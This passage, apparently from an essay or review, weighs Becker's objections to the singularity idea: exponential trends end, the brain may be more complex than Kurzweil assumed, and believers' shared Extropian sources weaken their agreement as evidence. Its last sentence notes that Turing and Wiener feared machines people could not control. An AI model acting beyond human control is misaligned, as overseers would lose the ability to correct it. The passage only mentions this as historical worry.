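Becker knows this and doesn't base his case on where the idea came from. He warns readers against laughing it off, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks people should take the argument seriously. His main objection is that exponential trends always end. The number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also thinks the brain may be far more powerful than Kurzweil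 assumed. Vinge had already allowed for both possibilities in his essay, and accepted that either might mean no singularity. Becker's evidence therefore makes one of Vinge's own exceptions more likely, and its strength doesn't depend on the idea's link to the Extropians.

Where people got an idea does matter when deciding how much weight to give their opinions. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the readers of an Extropian mailing list had all read Vinge or one another, so if they all believe in a coming singularity, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that conclusion separately. Turing's and Wiener's opinions carry more weight in this respect, because both men worried about machines that people could not control before Vinge had published anything.
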